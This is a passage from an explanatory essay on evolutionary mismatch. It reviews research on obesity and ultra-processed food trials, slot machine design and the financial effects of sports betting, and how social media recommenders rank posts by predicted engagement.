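In *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses*, Brassington, Arner and colleagues (2024) doubt the famine part of this story. Comparisons across many societies have not shown that hunter-gatherers are especially prone to famine. They move, switch foods and share what they have. Sharing also weakens the selection for storing fat that Neel's hypothesis requires, because fat people have less of an advantage over thin ones when the whole camp pools its food. Famines may have become a stronger selective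 force after farming began, but the evidence on who died in them and whether body fat saved anyone is complicated.

The biologist John Speakman has proposed instead that fatness was never an advantage. Genes that promote it may have spread by chance, because nothing selected against them. In a related version, predators once limited our ancestors' weight by catching the fattest, and that limit loosened when predators stopped being a serious threat. Brassington and colleagues consider both ideas largely untested.

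They also set out four predictions that a mismatch explanation of metabolic disease should meet, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. Genes should affect the risk of these diseases. They do, and researchers have found hundreds of relevant locations in the genome.
2. The diseases should be rare among people who live by subsistence and common in industrial societies. This also holds. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who forage and farm, have the lowest rate of coronary artery disease on record.
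3. Genes that now raise risk should carry signs of past selection. A variant common in Samoa that goes with higher body weight does carry them, and one worldwide analysis found signs of selection on genes for coronary artery disease more often than chance would produce. But a 2009 study of 30 variants linked to diabetes and obesity found no such pattern.
4. The same genes should help people in lean conditions and harm them amid plenty. This would be the most convincing evidence, and nobody has gathered it systematically. One suggestive case is a variant called APOE4, which raises the risk of heart disease in industrial populations. Among the Tsimane it appears to reduce inflammation without adding to that risk.

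The general idea of a mismatch has therefore held up better than Neel's account of how it arose. Brassington and colleagues also discuss a broader kind of thrift that could have evolved without famines. Humans have large brains, long lives and active bodies, which all take a lot of energy, and they carry more fat than other primates. If the whole species evolved to store energy, nearly everyone is somewhat vulnerable to cheap food, and genes affect how vulnerable each person is.

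### Eating more or moving less

People gain weight when they take in more energy than they use. Food has become cheaper, and machines have reduced physical labour. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers need to measure how much energy people use in ordinary life. Since 1982 they have been able to do this with doubly labelled water, which contains heavy forms of hydrogen and oxygen.

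The method, which Westerterp (2017), in *Doubly labelled water assessment of energy expenditure*, sets out in detail, depends on the different ways the two elements leave the body. The heavy hydrogen leaves only in water. The heavy oxygen leaves both in water and in the carbon dioxide that people breathe out. The difference between the two rates of loss therefore shows how much carbon dioxide a person produces. In its simplest form,

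carbon dioxide (moles a day) = (N / 2) × (K₁₈ − K₂)

where N is the amount of water in the body in moles, K₁₈ is the fraction of the heavy oxygen lost each day and K₂ is the fraction of the heavy hydrogen. The 2 is there because each molecule of carbon dioxide carries away two oxygen atoms. Take someone with 40 litres of body water, or about 2,220 moles, who loses 12 per cent of the oxygen and 10 per cent of the hydrogen a day. That person produces about 22 moles of carbon dioxide, or 500 litres. On a typical Western diet this corresponds to roughly 2,800 kilocalories (kcal).

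*Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues, 2012) measured the daily energy use of 30 Hadza adults in Tanzania, who got more than 95 per cent of their calories from wild food. The men walked about 11 km a day and the women about 6 km. Hadza men used 2,649 kcal a day and Western men 3,053, but the Hadza men weighed 51 kg on average and the Western men 81 kg. After adjustment for body size, the difference disappeared among both men and women. This is evidence against inactivity as the explanation for Western obesity, because that explanation predicts that the Hadza would use more energy than Westerners of the same size. Pontzer and colleagues suggested that daily energy use is largely an evolved trait and varies less with activity than most people assume. Bolivian women who farmed were an exception in their comparison, using more energy than either Hadza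 or Western women.

Thirty people are a small sample for such a surprising claim. *Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 4,213 adults in 34 populations, from hunter-gatherers to Norwegians. People in richer countries were larger and used more energy in total, but for a given body size they used about 6 per cent less than people in the least developed economies. Most of that difference was in energy used at rest, and energy used for activity was not significantly lower.

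Lower energy use accounted for only about a tenth of the extra body fat in richer populations. The men in the most developed countries had 12.5 percentage points more body fat than the hunter-gatherer men. The largest difference in energy use between economic groups would account for about one point.

McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to people eating more, but they didn't measure what anyone ate. They inferred it from what energy use failed to explain, which is reasonable but would also count the effect of any overlooked cause as eating more. Two facts support the inference: people whose weight is stable must eat as much energy as they use, and people in rich countries use more. In the 25 populations with suitable data, body fat also rose with the share of ultra-processed food in the diet. The result doesn't conflict with the finding that diet explained little among the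 Turkana and Orang Asli, because people's recall of three ingredients is a poor measure of total calories.

Some of the extra weight is also beneficial, and the harm comes from the added fat. Much of the rise in body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) with development came from lean tissue, as one would expect where children are better fed.

### Feeding trials

If people overeat mainly because food is cheap and always available, the type of food should make little difference to how much they eat. Trials can test this by letting volunteers eat as much as they want of different diets. Most have used Nova, a classification by the Brazilian researcher Carlos Monteiro and colleagues that sorts food into four groups by how much manufacturers have processed it and why. The fourth group, ultra-processed food, is made industrially from refined ingredients and additives that home cooks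 rarely use. It includes soft drinks, instant noodles, most breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread.

Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published the best-known trial in 2019. Twenty adults lived on a research ward for 28 days. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. According to *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, which reanalyses the trial's data, Hall's team matched the two diets for calories offered, sugar, fibre, salt and the balance of protein, fat and carbohydrate. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a review of such trials, reports that participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

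Participants ate about 500 kcal a day more on one diet, although they rated the two equally pleasant. This fits the distinction between wanting and liking, but a delayed feeling of fullness would produce the same result.

The additional calories came from carbohydrate and fat, with no increase in protein. According to one theory, protein leverage, people keep eating until they get enough protein, so they eat more when their diet is low in it. O’Neill (2026), in *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, describes a German trial that raised the protein in an ultra-processed diet from 13 to 30 per cent of energy. Participants ate about 200 kcal a day less but still took in more energy than they used, so a lack of protein can explain at most part of the overeating.

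Forde, Mars and de Graaf (2020), in *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing*, proposed a different explanation. Hall's team had matched the diets for energy per gram only when drinks were included. The solid food in the ultra-processed diet had more energy per gram, and people ate it faster. Oosterlinck and Segers (2026), in *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods*, give the speeds as 48 kcal a minute on the ultra-processed diet and 31 on the unprocessed one. Signals of fullness take time to build, so a person who eats quickly can eat more before those signals have much effect.

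The longest of these trials, UPDATE, had a more mixed result. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports on 55 overweight or obese adults in England who had free food delivered to their homes, again in unlimited amounts. They ate each diet for eight weeks, and both diets followed the official British guidelines on fat, sugar, fibre and vegetables. People lost weight on both, about 2 per cent on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food.

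The difference between the diets supports Hall's result, but the weight loss on ultra-processed food shows that such food does not always make people heavier. These participants already got about two-thirds of their calories from it before the trial, and they lost weight when they switched to a version with a better nutritional balance. The estimated difference is uncertain because 91 per cent of the participants were women and the result depended on which diet came first. Ten people withdrew while eating the minimally processed diet and none while eating the ultra-processed one, and those who stayed rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour and convenience. The minimally processed diet may therefore do less good overall if more people give it up, even if it works better for those who stay on it.

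### Changing only the speed

Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, directly tested the eating-speed explanation. Both diets were made up of ordinary Dutch supermarket products and got about 95 per cent of their energy from ultra-processed food, but one had soft textures that people eat quickly and the other had harder or chewier textures that slow them down. The 41 volunteers ate each diet for two weeks. On weekdays the researchers filmed the meals to time them, and they weighed what people left. They told the volunteers that the trial was about types of protein, and only four guessed that it was about texture or speed.

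People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slower diet, 2,301 kcal compared with 2,671. They liked the two diets equally and felt about equally full after meals. The effect did not fade over the two weeks, and 37 of the 41 participants ate at least 80 kcal a day less on the slower diet.

Both diets were ultra-processed, so processing alone can't explain the gap. The most likely cause is texture, and the speed of eating it allows. But the diets also differed in fat, which supplied 33 per cent of the energy in the faster diet and 22 per cent in the slower one, and people on the faster diet ate considerably more sugar. Adjusting for fat reduced the gap only to 310 kcal, which is fairly reassuring, though a statistical correction is weaker than matching the diets from the start. A public–private research partnership paid for the trial, and Forde has received fees from several food companies, which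 might welcome a finding that processing is not to blame. However, the team registered its analysis plan in advance.

The trial also had no unprocessed diet, so it can't show that processing is harmless. An earlier experiment in Singapore, which O'Neill summarises, varied both texture and processing. Fifty people each ate four lunches, one for each combination of soft or hard and ultra-processed or minimally processed. They ate 21 to 26 per cent less when the meal was hard, whether or not it was ultra-processed. They ate the most when it was soft and ultra-processed, about 300 kcal more than when it was hard and minimally processed.

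*Satiety responsiveness following dietary exposure to ultra-processed foods* (van Bruinessen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Dutch trial, tested whether ultra-processed food damages the body's signals of fullness, as some researchers have suggested. Thirty-two of the volunteers ate a fixed test meal before the trial and again near the end of each diet, and the response of four appetite hormones did not change. Two weeks is a short test, and the volunteers were healthy young adults, but the result suggests that the signals still work and that people eat soft food too fast for the signals to stop them in time.

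### What 369 kilocalories a day adds up to

A difference of 369 kcal a day comes to about 135,000 kcal a year. A kilogram of body fat stores roughly 7,700 kcal, so simple multiplication implies that a person would end the year 17 kg heavier on the faster diet than on the slower one. After ten years the difference would be 175 kg, which is absurd.

The main error is to assume that the surplus stays the same. A heavier body uses more energy, both at rest and in motion, so the gap between what a person eats and uses shrinks as weight rises. A common estimate is that each additional kilogram uses about 22 kcal a day. If people go on eating 369 kcal more, the difference in weight after t days is

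(369 / 22) × (1 − exp(−22t / 7,700))

| Time on the diets | Simple multiplication (kg) | Allowing for a heavier body (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 | 11 |
| 3 years | 52 | 16 |
| 10 years | 175 | 17 |

Weight levels off at about 17 kg above the starting point, where the larger body burns all of the extra 369 kcal. Even this is more of an upper limit than a forecast, because few people eat only fast food or only slow food in this sense, and appetite may weaken as weight rises. The 369 kcal is also the difference between two diets, neither of which made Forde and colleagues' volunteers measurably heavier. Over two weeks, it should produce a weight difference of about 0.7 kg, which ordinary changes in body water can easily hide. The volunteers did lose 0.43 kg of fat on the slower diet.

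Short trials can also exaggerate a diet's effect on weight. The extra 508 kcal a day that participants ate on the ultra-processed diet in Hall's trial should have produced a difference of about 0.9 kg between the diets in two weeks, but the actual difference was 1.8 kg. Much of that difference was probably water and food in the gut, since participants gained only 0.4 kg of fat on the ultra-processed diet.

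### Whether "ultra-processed" is the right category

If texture explains much of the effect, "ultra-processed" may be too broad a term. Oosterlinck and Segers list nine properties that people cite to explain the appeal of ultra-processed food, including engineered flavour, high energy density, softness, variety, low price, marketing and long shelf life. None is unique to ultra-processed food. People consume unprocessed foods at an average of about 36 kcal a minute and ultra-processed foods at about 69, but rates vary widely within both groups. People consume whole milk and orange juice at more than 230 kcal a minute, and powdered vegetable soup at 9. Oosterlinck and Segers conclude that ultra-processed foods continue the long history of cooking, grinding and fermenting, and differ mainly in scoring higher on these properties on average and combining more of them.

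Defenders of the term reply that it is practical, because a government can identify ultra-processed products from their ingredient lists but would have to test each product to learn how fast people eat it. The American dietary guidelines for 2025 to 2030 recommend limiting highly processed food, while Britain's scientific advisers have judged the evidence insufficient to include ultra-processing in British guidelines.

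The category also only loosely matches the idea of a tuned stimulus. Some products clearly are tuned. American manufacturers introduced about 1,600 new lines of salty snacks between 2002 and 2009, and variety leads people to eat more. But softness can be a side effect of cheap refined flour, and home-made mashed potato is soft too. People can overeat a food that nobody designed to be overeaten, just as jewel beetles are drawn to bottles that nobody designed to attract them.

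The timing suggests that other causes also matter. Oosterlinck and Segers report that ultra-processed food has supplied a fairly constant 55 to 65 per cent of calories in the United States and Britain since about 2000. Over roughly the same period, adult obesity in the United States rose from about 30 to about 40 per cent. Slow effects of earlier changes in diet, larger portions, or changes within the ultra-processed category could explain some of that increase.

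### Who stays lean

Most people in rich countries are not obese, even though nearly all of them can buy more calories than they need. In national surveys from the early 2020s, about 60 per cent of adults in the United States and 70 per cent in England had a BMI below 30, the usual threshold for obesity. Some of these adults had been obese before or will be later, so the share who never become obese is smaller. According to Dicken and colleagues, nearly two-thirds of British adults are overweight or obese. But the evidence that a BMI between 25 and 30, the overweight range, harms health is mixed, so cheap food has probably harmed fewer people than that.

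Genes can help explain who becomes obese once food is plentiful, but they change too little in fifty years to explain why obesity became common. Twin studies in rich countries usually attribute around half or more of the variation in BMI to genes, although scores calculated from known genetic variants still predict obesity only weakly. The environment can still have a strong effect, since a gene that increases appetite makes little difference to someone who can't get more food.

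Income affects which calories people buy. Between 2004 and 2016, ultra-processed food in the United States cost 40 to 60 cents per 100 kcal, while unprocessed food cost $1 to $1.40. Americans who have trouble affording food eat more of the ultra-processed kind. But low income can't be a general cause of obesity, because among the Daasanach, better-off people carry more fat. People with more money buy more calories where calories are scarce, but where calories are plentiful they can buy fresher food and the time to prepare it.

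The environment seems to affect almost everyone, though by very different amounts. Forde and colleagues' volunteers were lean, with an average BMI of 23, yet all of them ate faster when the food was soft, and 37 of them also ate more, by 80 to 773 kcal a day. They may have stayed lean partly because of what they normally chose to eat, since the trial excluded anyone who got more than half of their food by weight from ultra-processed products.

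Some remedies act on the food supply. Denmark, Canada and the United States, among others, have banned industrial trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, without requiring consumers to do anything. When Quebec banned fast-food advertising, people there became 13 per cent less likely to buy fast food, according to a study that Oosterlinck and Segers cite. Changing the texture of food might add little to its cost, since the ingredients for Forde's slower diet cost €37 a day and those for the faster one €36. Other remedies, such as appetite-reducing drugs, act on the drive to eat. Advice has done much less. British participants in UPDATE lost weight on delivered meals that met the official guidelines, but fewer than one British adult in a thousand follows all of those guidelines unaided.

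## Gambling machines and phone betting

Eating eventually makes a person full, but gambling produces no similar bodily signal to stop. A win rarely ends the wish to play, and a loss can strengthen it. Gambling is also easier to measure than eating, because machines have fixed odds and betting shows up in bank records.

### Why uncertain rewards hold attention

In the 1950s the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck a key for grain. When grain arrived after a fixed number of pecks, such as fifty, the birds usually paused after eating. On a variable-ratio schedule, which is much like the way a slot machine pays out, grain arrived after fifty pecks on average, but any peck might bring it. The birds then pecked fast and hardly paused. Animals used to unpredictable rewards also keep responding for longer once the rewards stop.

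This persistence may once have been sensible. Suppose a forager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a patch has run out, and that in a good patch each attempt succeeds with probability p. After n failures in a row, the chance that the patch has run out is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a patch is empty. If attempts in a good patch succeed nine times in ten, two failures raise that chance to 92 per cent. If they succeed one time in ten, it takes 44 failures, and an animal that gave up sooner would abandon many good patches. Kristen Hawkes and other anthropologists who followed Hadza hunters in the 1980s found that men pursuing large animals failed on about 97 per cent of days. At that rate, a hunter would catch no large animal in about two fortnights out of three, so a man who gave up after one bad fortnight would soon have stopped hunting them.

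The foraging account is plausible but hard to test, since ordinary learning could produce the same persistence without an inherited drive. It is still useful for showing how slot machines differ from foraging. Foraging yields enough food on average to make up for the effort, or foragers would starve, while slot machine players lose money on average. Foragers can also learn from failure where to look next, but players can't learn anything about the next spin from a run of losses.

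### Foragers who gamble

The Hadza also gamble, which weakens the idea that games of chance are too new for human minds to handle. The anthropologist James Woodburn, who began working with them in the late 1950s, described men spending hours throwing bark discs against a tree and betting on how they landed. They staked metal-tipped arrows, knives, beads and cloth, but never their bows. Other players pressed winners to continue, so winners often lost what they had gained. Woodburn thought the game helped stop anyone from accumulating much more than others.

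No house takes a share of these bets, so the players as a group lose nothing. A man can stake only what he has with him, and he keeps the bow he needs for hunting. The pressure on winners also fits later research on sharing. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* reports that hunter-gatherers often seem more selfish than Americans or Europeans in experiments that only let them give. When the researchers also let Hadza participants take, the results changed dramatically. Equality among the Hadza may depend more on people's readiness to claim a share than on generosity.

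Gambling does not even out wealth everywhere. Aboriginal people in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, have used it both to redistribute and to accumulate cash. Many other societies apparently had no gambling before outsiders introduced it, so a taste for uncertain rewards doesn't make gambling inevitable. Any mismatch probably lies in features that commercial gambling adds, such as speed, credit and an opponent who always profits in the long run.

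### How a slot machine takes money

On a modern machine, the player chooses how many lines to bet on and how much to stake on each, then presses a button. A random number generator determines the outcome at once, and the spinning reels only display it. On many machines, the generator picks a position on a "virtual reel" that is longer than the reel the player sees, and the designer assigns a visible symbol to each position.

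Suppose each of three visible reels has 22 positions, one of them a jackpot symbol. A player who trusted the display would put the odds of three jackpot symbols at 1 in 10,648. If each virtual reel has 64 positions and only one leads to the jackpot symbol, the true odds are 1 in 262,144. The designer can also assign ten of the 64 positions to the spaces just above and below the jackpot symbol. On each reel, that symbol will then stop one place off the line on 16 per cent of spins, compared with 9 per cent if all 22 visible positions were equally likely. Losses of this kind, which look almost like wins, are called near misses.

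Researchers call another kind of loss a "loss disguised as a win." *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost five cents, but the machine plays much the same sounds and animations as for a real win. This depends on having many lines, because a 15-cent payout would be a clear win if the player had bet one cent on a single line.

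The average cost of playing is simple to work out:

expected loss per hour = stake per spin × spins per hour × (1 − payback rate)

The payback rate is the share of stakes the machine returns in the long run. The figures below are illustrative. A speed of 600 spins an hour means one spin every six seconds.

| Stake per spin | Spins per hour | Payback rate | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
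| $0.20 | 600 | 90% | $12 |
| $1 | 600 | 90% | $60 |
| $1 | 900 | 90% | $90 |
| $1 | 300 | 90% | $30 |
| $1 | 600 | 95% | $30 |

Halving the speed of play reduces a player's losses over a given time as much as halving the machine's share of each bet. At a 90 per cent payback rate, a player who brings $100 and keeps betting the winnings will lose it all after about 1,000 one-dollar spins on average, in less than two hours. A player who bets each dollar only once will leave with $90 on average. Some sessions still end in profit, which keeps the reward uncertain.

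### Experiments on near misses and disguised losses

Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost winning encourages people to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner. The evidence since then is mixed. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, reports that people prefer machines with more near misses when the odds of winning are equal, while pigeons given a similar choice tend to avoid them. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* cites research in which near misses prolonged play more when they made up 30 per cent of spins than when they made up 15 or 45 per cent. The usual explanation is that near misses must be common enough to seem to predict a win, but not so common that the player learns they don't. The stronger effect at 30 per cent could also be due to chance, so it needs replication.

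*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reports a more direct test of whether a near miss acts as a small reward. If it does, an animal that has stopped receiving real rewards should go on responding for longer when it sees near misses than when it sees obvious losses. The pigeons did not respond for longer, and when the researchers repeated the procedure with people, they again found no support for the effect. People may still choose a machine with near misses because they find it more exciting or misjudge its odds. But the popular claim that each near miss works like a small win has much weaker support than its reputation suggests.

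The case against disguised losses is better. *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play* describes experiments in which players' skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose more after wins than after losses, and most after large wins. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) compared two versions of a simulated slot machine. After a disguised loss, the standard version played a cheerful sound and the other played the negative sound used for ordinary losses. Players typically pause longer after a win before spinning again. With the negative sound, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses, and they gave lower estimates of how often they had won. Altering the cue weakened the response, as it did when white borders made solar panels less attractive to insects.

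### American sports betting after 2018

In May 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept most sports betting out of every state but Nevada. Since then 38 states have allowed people to bet by phone, starting at different times. Economists can therefore measure how much household finances changed in a state after it legalised betting, and subtract the change over the same period in states that had not yet legalised it. This removes the effect of anything that affected all states equally, including much of the effect of the pandemic. The comparison is valid only if household finances in the two groups of states would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

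Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, used this design on the bank and card transactions of 230,171 households. After legalisation, net investment in stockbroking accounts fell by about 14 per cent. People did not cut back on lotteries or online poker to pay for their bets, and they spent more on restaurants and other entertainment. Households already short of money ran up about $368 more in credit card debt than better-off ones, equal to 8 per cent of average card debt.

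Baker and colleagues also estimated that each dollar deposited with a betting site reduced net investment by just under a dollar. This estimate is less secure, and its direction is more credible than its size. Because men place most sports bets, the researchers used the predicted sex of the account holder to isolate the effect of betting. This method fails if men's investments changed for another reason at the same time, such as a shift in how they traded after the pandemic.

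In *Sports Betting Across Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Goss and Mangrum (2026) found that legalisation increased spending on betting sites about tenfold and raised the share of people betting in a given quarter by 3.1 percentage points. The share of people at least 90 days behind on a debt rose by 0.31 points, from 10.7 per cent. Among people under 40, credit card delinquency rose by about 1.0 point, from 12.9 per cent. If all the extra delinquency fell on new bettors, their delinquency rate would have risen by about 10 points (0.31 divided by 0.031), though Goss and Mangrum call this calculation rough.

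Their results near state borders suggest it may be too high. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, the share of people betting in a given quarter rose by only 0.44 percentage points, but credit card delinquency among people under 40 rose by 1.25 points. Even if every new bettor had been under 40, most would have had to fall behind on a card to produce that increase. Some bets are probably missing from the data, since surveys find that 10 to 15 per cent of adults bet online in a given year. But something besides betting probably contributed too.

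Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024) reported larger estimates in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, which compared credit records in states with different kinds of betting. In the published version, which draws on about seven million consumers, average credit scores fell by 0.7 points after any legalisation and by about 12 points when states added online betting to in-person betting. The contrast suggests that ease of access matters more than legality. But the 12-point fall is hard to accept. If one adult in ten bets, bettors' scores would have to fall by an average of 120 points, on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850. Goss and Mangrum found a fall of about one point in the median score.

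The two teams also disagree about bankruptcy, perhaps mostly because they measured it differently. Hollenbeck's team found that bankruptcies rose by about 25 per cent, or one more for every 10,000 consumers, according to *Online Sports Betting Significantly Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests* in the Daily Citizen, which is published by a Christian group that opposes gambling. Goss and Mangrum did not find a rise, but they measured the share of people with any bankruptcy on file, however old. Even one extra bankruptcy per 10,000 consumers every quarter for three years would raise that share by only 0.12 percentage points, too little for their method to detect reliably.

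Guo, Peng and Meyerhoefer (2026), in *Wagering the Bread Money*, found that more households went short of food after legalisation, and that the effect lasted three to five months during each American football season. This timing makes a general economic decline an unlikely cause. They estimate that legalisation in nine states left 284,000 more households without enough food.

Some economists disagree. Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, told the trade publication InGame that states that legalised early had done better financially than others. But he compared statewide totals, in which harm to a few per cent of residents could easily go unnoticed. Industry representatives told Fortune that the pandemic may have distorted the results and that bettors see their losses as the price of entertainment. Most bettors probably do see them that way, so it matters how many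 do not.

### The minority who pay most

A 2024 review in *The Lancet Public Health* of surveys from 68 countries and territories estimated that 46 per cent of adults had gambled in the past year and that 1.4 per cent had a serious gambling problem, or about 3 per cent of gamblers. The rate was about 9 per cent among people who bet on sports and 16 per cent among those who played online slots or casino games. These games may cause more problems, but they may also attract people who already have them.

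A small share of people provides much of the revenue from gambling. Fortune reports that problem and at-risk gamblers make up about 7 per cent of Connecticut residents and provide 71 per cent of the state's legal gambling revenue. This group includes people with early warning signs as well as those with serious problems, and surveys of gamblers' spending are unreliable. Daily Citizen cites a Wall Street Journal report that PointsBet, a betting company, made 70 per cent of its profit in one year from 0.5 per cent of its customers, though some of those customers may simply have been rich.

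The average loss describes almost nobody in such a population. If Connecticut's residents lost an average of $200 a year, its shares would imply that people in the 7 per cent lost about $2,030 each and everyone else about $62. Most people could lose $62 without noticing, but $2,030 is several car payments. Someone forecasting from the average would expect a mild nuisance for everyone and miss that gambling is harmless to most people and damaging to a few.

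The same problem affects forecasts of how abundant AI entertainment or companionship would affect people. Average well-being could change little even if one person in fifty developed a serious problem, and stories about ruined individuals are weak evidence about the typical user. A useful forecast needs to cover the whole distribution of users, including how much more the heaviest users consume when a product gets cheaper or more compelling.

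Concentration also affects the industry's incentives, because it would lose more than a third of its revenue if the 7 per cent in Connecticut halved their gambling and nobody else changed. In the 2026 version of their study, Baker and colleagues found the harm concentrated among frequent bettors and households with low savings. According to the Ford School (2026), the University of Michigan's public policy school, bettors with low savings, past overdrafts and heavier debts spend twice the share of their income on sports betting that more financially comfortable bettors do.

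### How betting apps tune their offers

Companies have kept adjusting the product since legalisation removed a limit on betting. Apps now take bets on the speed of a single baseball pitch, which brings the pace of sports betting closer to that of a slot machine. CBS News reports that average quarterly deposits by active bettors rose from around $500 to $1,250 in five years. Deposits overstate losses, since bettors withdraw some of the money, but the increase gives little sign that people quickly get enough.

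Companies also adjust offers to the individual. In 2021 the *New York Times* described the records that the British app Sky Bet and its contractors kept on one problem gambler. After he stopped playing, the company's software marked him as a customer to win back, and a model estimated how much he would be worth if he returned. Baker and colleagues note that betting sites often limit or ban customers who win too much, so they can treat customers differently based on their results.

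This is good evidence that personalisation happens, but it doesn't show how much it adds to customers' losses. To measure that, a company would have to send personalised offers to randomly chosen customers and standard offers to the others. Companies can easily run such trials, but outsiders seldom see the results.

### What limits have achieved

The most visible use of stake limits has been in Britain. Until 2019, gamblers in betting shops could stake £100 every 20 seconds on electronic roulette, where the house keeps 1/37 of stakes on average. Someone betting at that rate could expect to lose £486 an hour. The government then cut the maximum stake to £2, which reduced the expected loss to just under £10 an hour. Few people had always bet the old maximum, so the typical saving was much smaller, and some players could move to other games.

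In 2021 Britain's Gambling Commission slowed online slots by requiring each spin to take at least 2.5 seconds, and banned celebrations of payouts no larger than the stake. It later reported that play had become less intense and that a slight rise in stakes had not cancelled the benefit. In 2025 the government added a stake limit of £5, or £2 for players under 25. But someone who stakes £5 every 2.5 seconds on a slot with a 95 per cent payback rate can still lose £360 an hour.

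Norway went further and removed all its slot machines in 2007. Fewer people gambled, calls to the national helpline fell, and researchers saw little sign that players had moved to other games. Two years later the state introduced slower machines that required a personal card and enforced loss limits. A complete ban is easier to evaluate than a small rule change, but phones have since made such a ban much harder to enforce.

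Self-exclusion lets gamblers ask companies to refuse their bets. People who sign up usually report gambling less afterwards, but they already want to stop, and few studies compare them with similar people who didn't sign up. Self-exclusion works only if it covers every company that takes their bets. In *He was banned by betting sites, and filed for bankruptcy*, Allyn (2026) describes a man who relapsed on Kalshi, a prediction market where users buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a team winning a match. Experts told Allyn that gambling addicts often relapse on prediction markets because the companies avoid state consumer protections.

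Monthly trading on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, much of it on sport, rose from $2 billion in early 2025 to nearly $50 billion in June 2026, according to Semafor. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are financial products under federal law, so state gambling rules don't apply. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in August 2026 in a case about Nevada (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*). But three appeals courts have split on the question, and Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, expects that the Supreme Court will have to settle it. In late October, Utah charged Kalshi and its founders with felonies, a day after the federal government sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

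## Social media and video feeds

Social media companies mostly sell advertising, so they earn more when users keep looking, whereas betting companies earn more when customers stake more. More than five billion people use social media, for an average of over two hours a day, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). A feed usually costs users no money, so any harm has to come mainly from what they see, how they compare themselves with others, or missing what they would otherwise have done with the time.

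### How a feed learns what holds attention

Much of what fills a feed would have interested people long before screens existed. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that human minds evolved to track reputations, detect threats and form coalitions, and that people tend to watch and copy those of high standing. Bad news attracts more attention than good news because ignoring a real danger could be fatal. These claims about ancestral life are reasonable, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much each interest adds to the time people spend online.

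A village has only so many quarrels to hear about and admired people to envy. A feed draws on millions of strangers, so there is always something new to see, and its counts of likes and followers let people continually track their own rank.

All of this removes a limit. The tuning comes from the recommender, the software that chooses what each user sees next. It predicts how likely the user is to respond to each available post in various ways. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's (now X's) recommender predicted ten kinds of response, including replying, reposting and lingering for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts by their scores. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and lingering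 5. With invented probabilities, two posts might compare as follows.

| Post | Like | Reply | Long look | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.30 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 4% | 6% | 5% | 0.89 |

The insult ranks first, although the user is less likely to like it. The system then records the user's response and adjusts its predictions. Nobody at the company has to decide to promote insults. People who post soon notice what gets replies and produce more of it. Tinbergen also varied a stimulus and counted responses when he showed painted rods to gull chicks, but a recommender does this all day for each user separately.

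Lerman argues that training on behaviour favours quick reactions over considered judgement, because quick reactions are more frequent and easier to predict. If so, a feed could get better at predicting clicks without getting better at showing people what they value.

### What people click and what they say they want

Milli's team tested this on 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen, and the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order.

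The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings usually vary), and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier, by 0.27, and thought worse of the other side. They still slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, by 0.06, but for political posts they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18.

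This finding is much weaker than the common claim that feeds show people things they hate. The ranking barely increased users' approval, and reduced it for political content, but Twitter's own experiments had found that it made people spend longer on the site. Several groups have since built formal models of users whose clicks conflict with their judgement.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, putting the ones that person wanted first. The posts in the resulting list were happier and less angry. They were also less hostile, but mainly because fewer came from the other side, and attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. Even people who choose carefully can end up hearing only from their allies. A real feed built on such ratings could draw on far more than twenty posts, so its results might differ.

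A single-session study also can't measure lasting effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues changed the ranking of Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant effect on how users felt about their political opponents.

### Experiments on quitting

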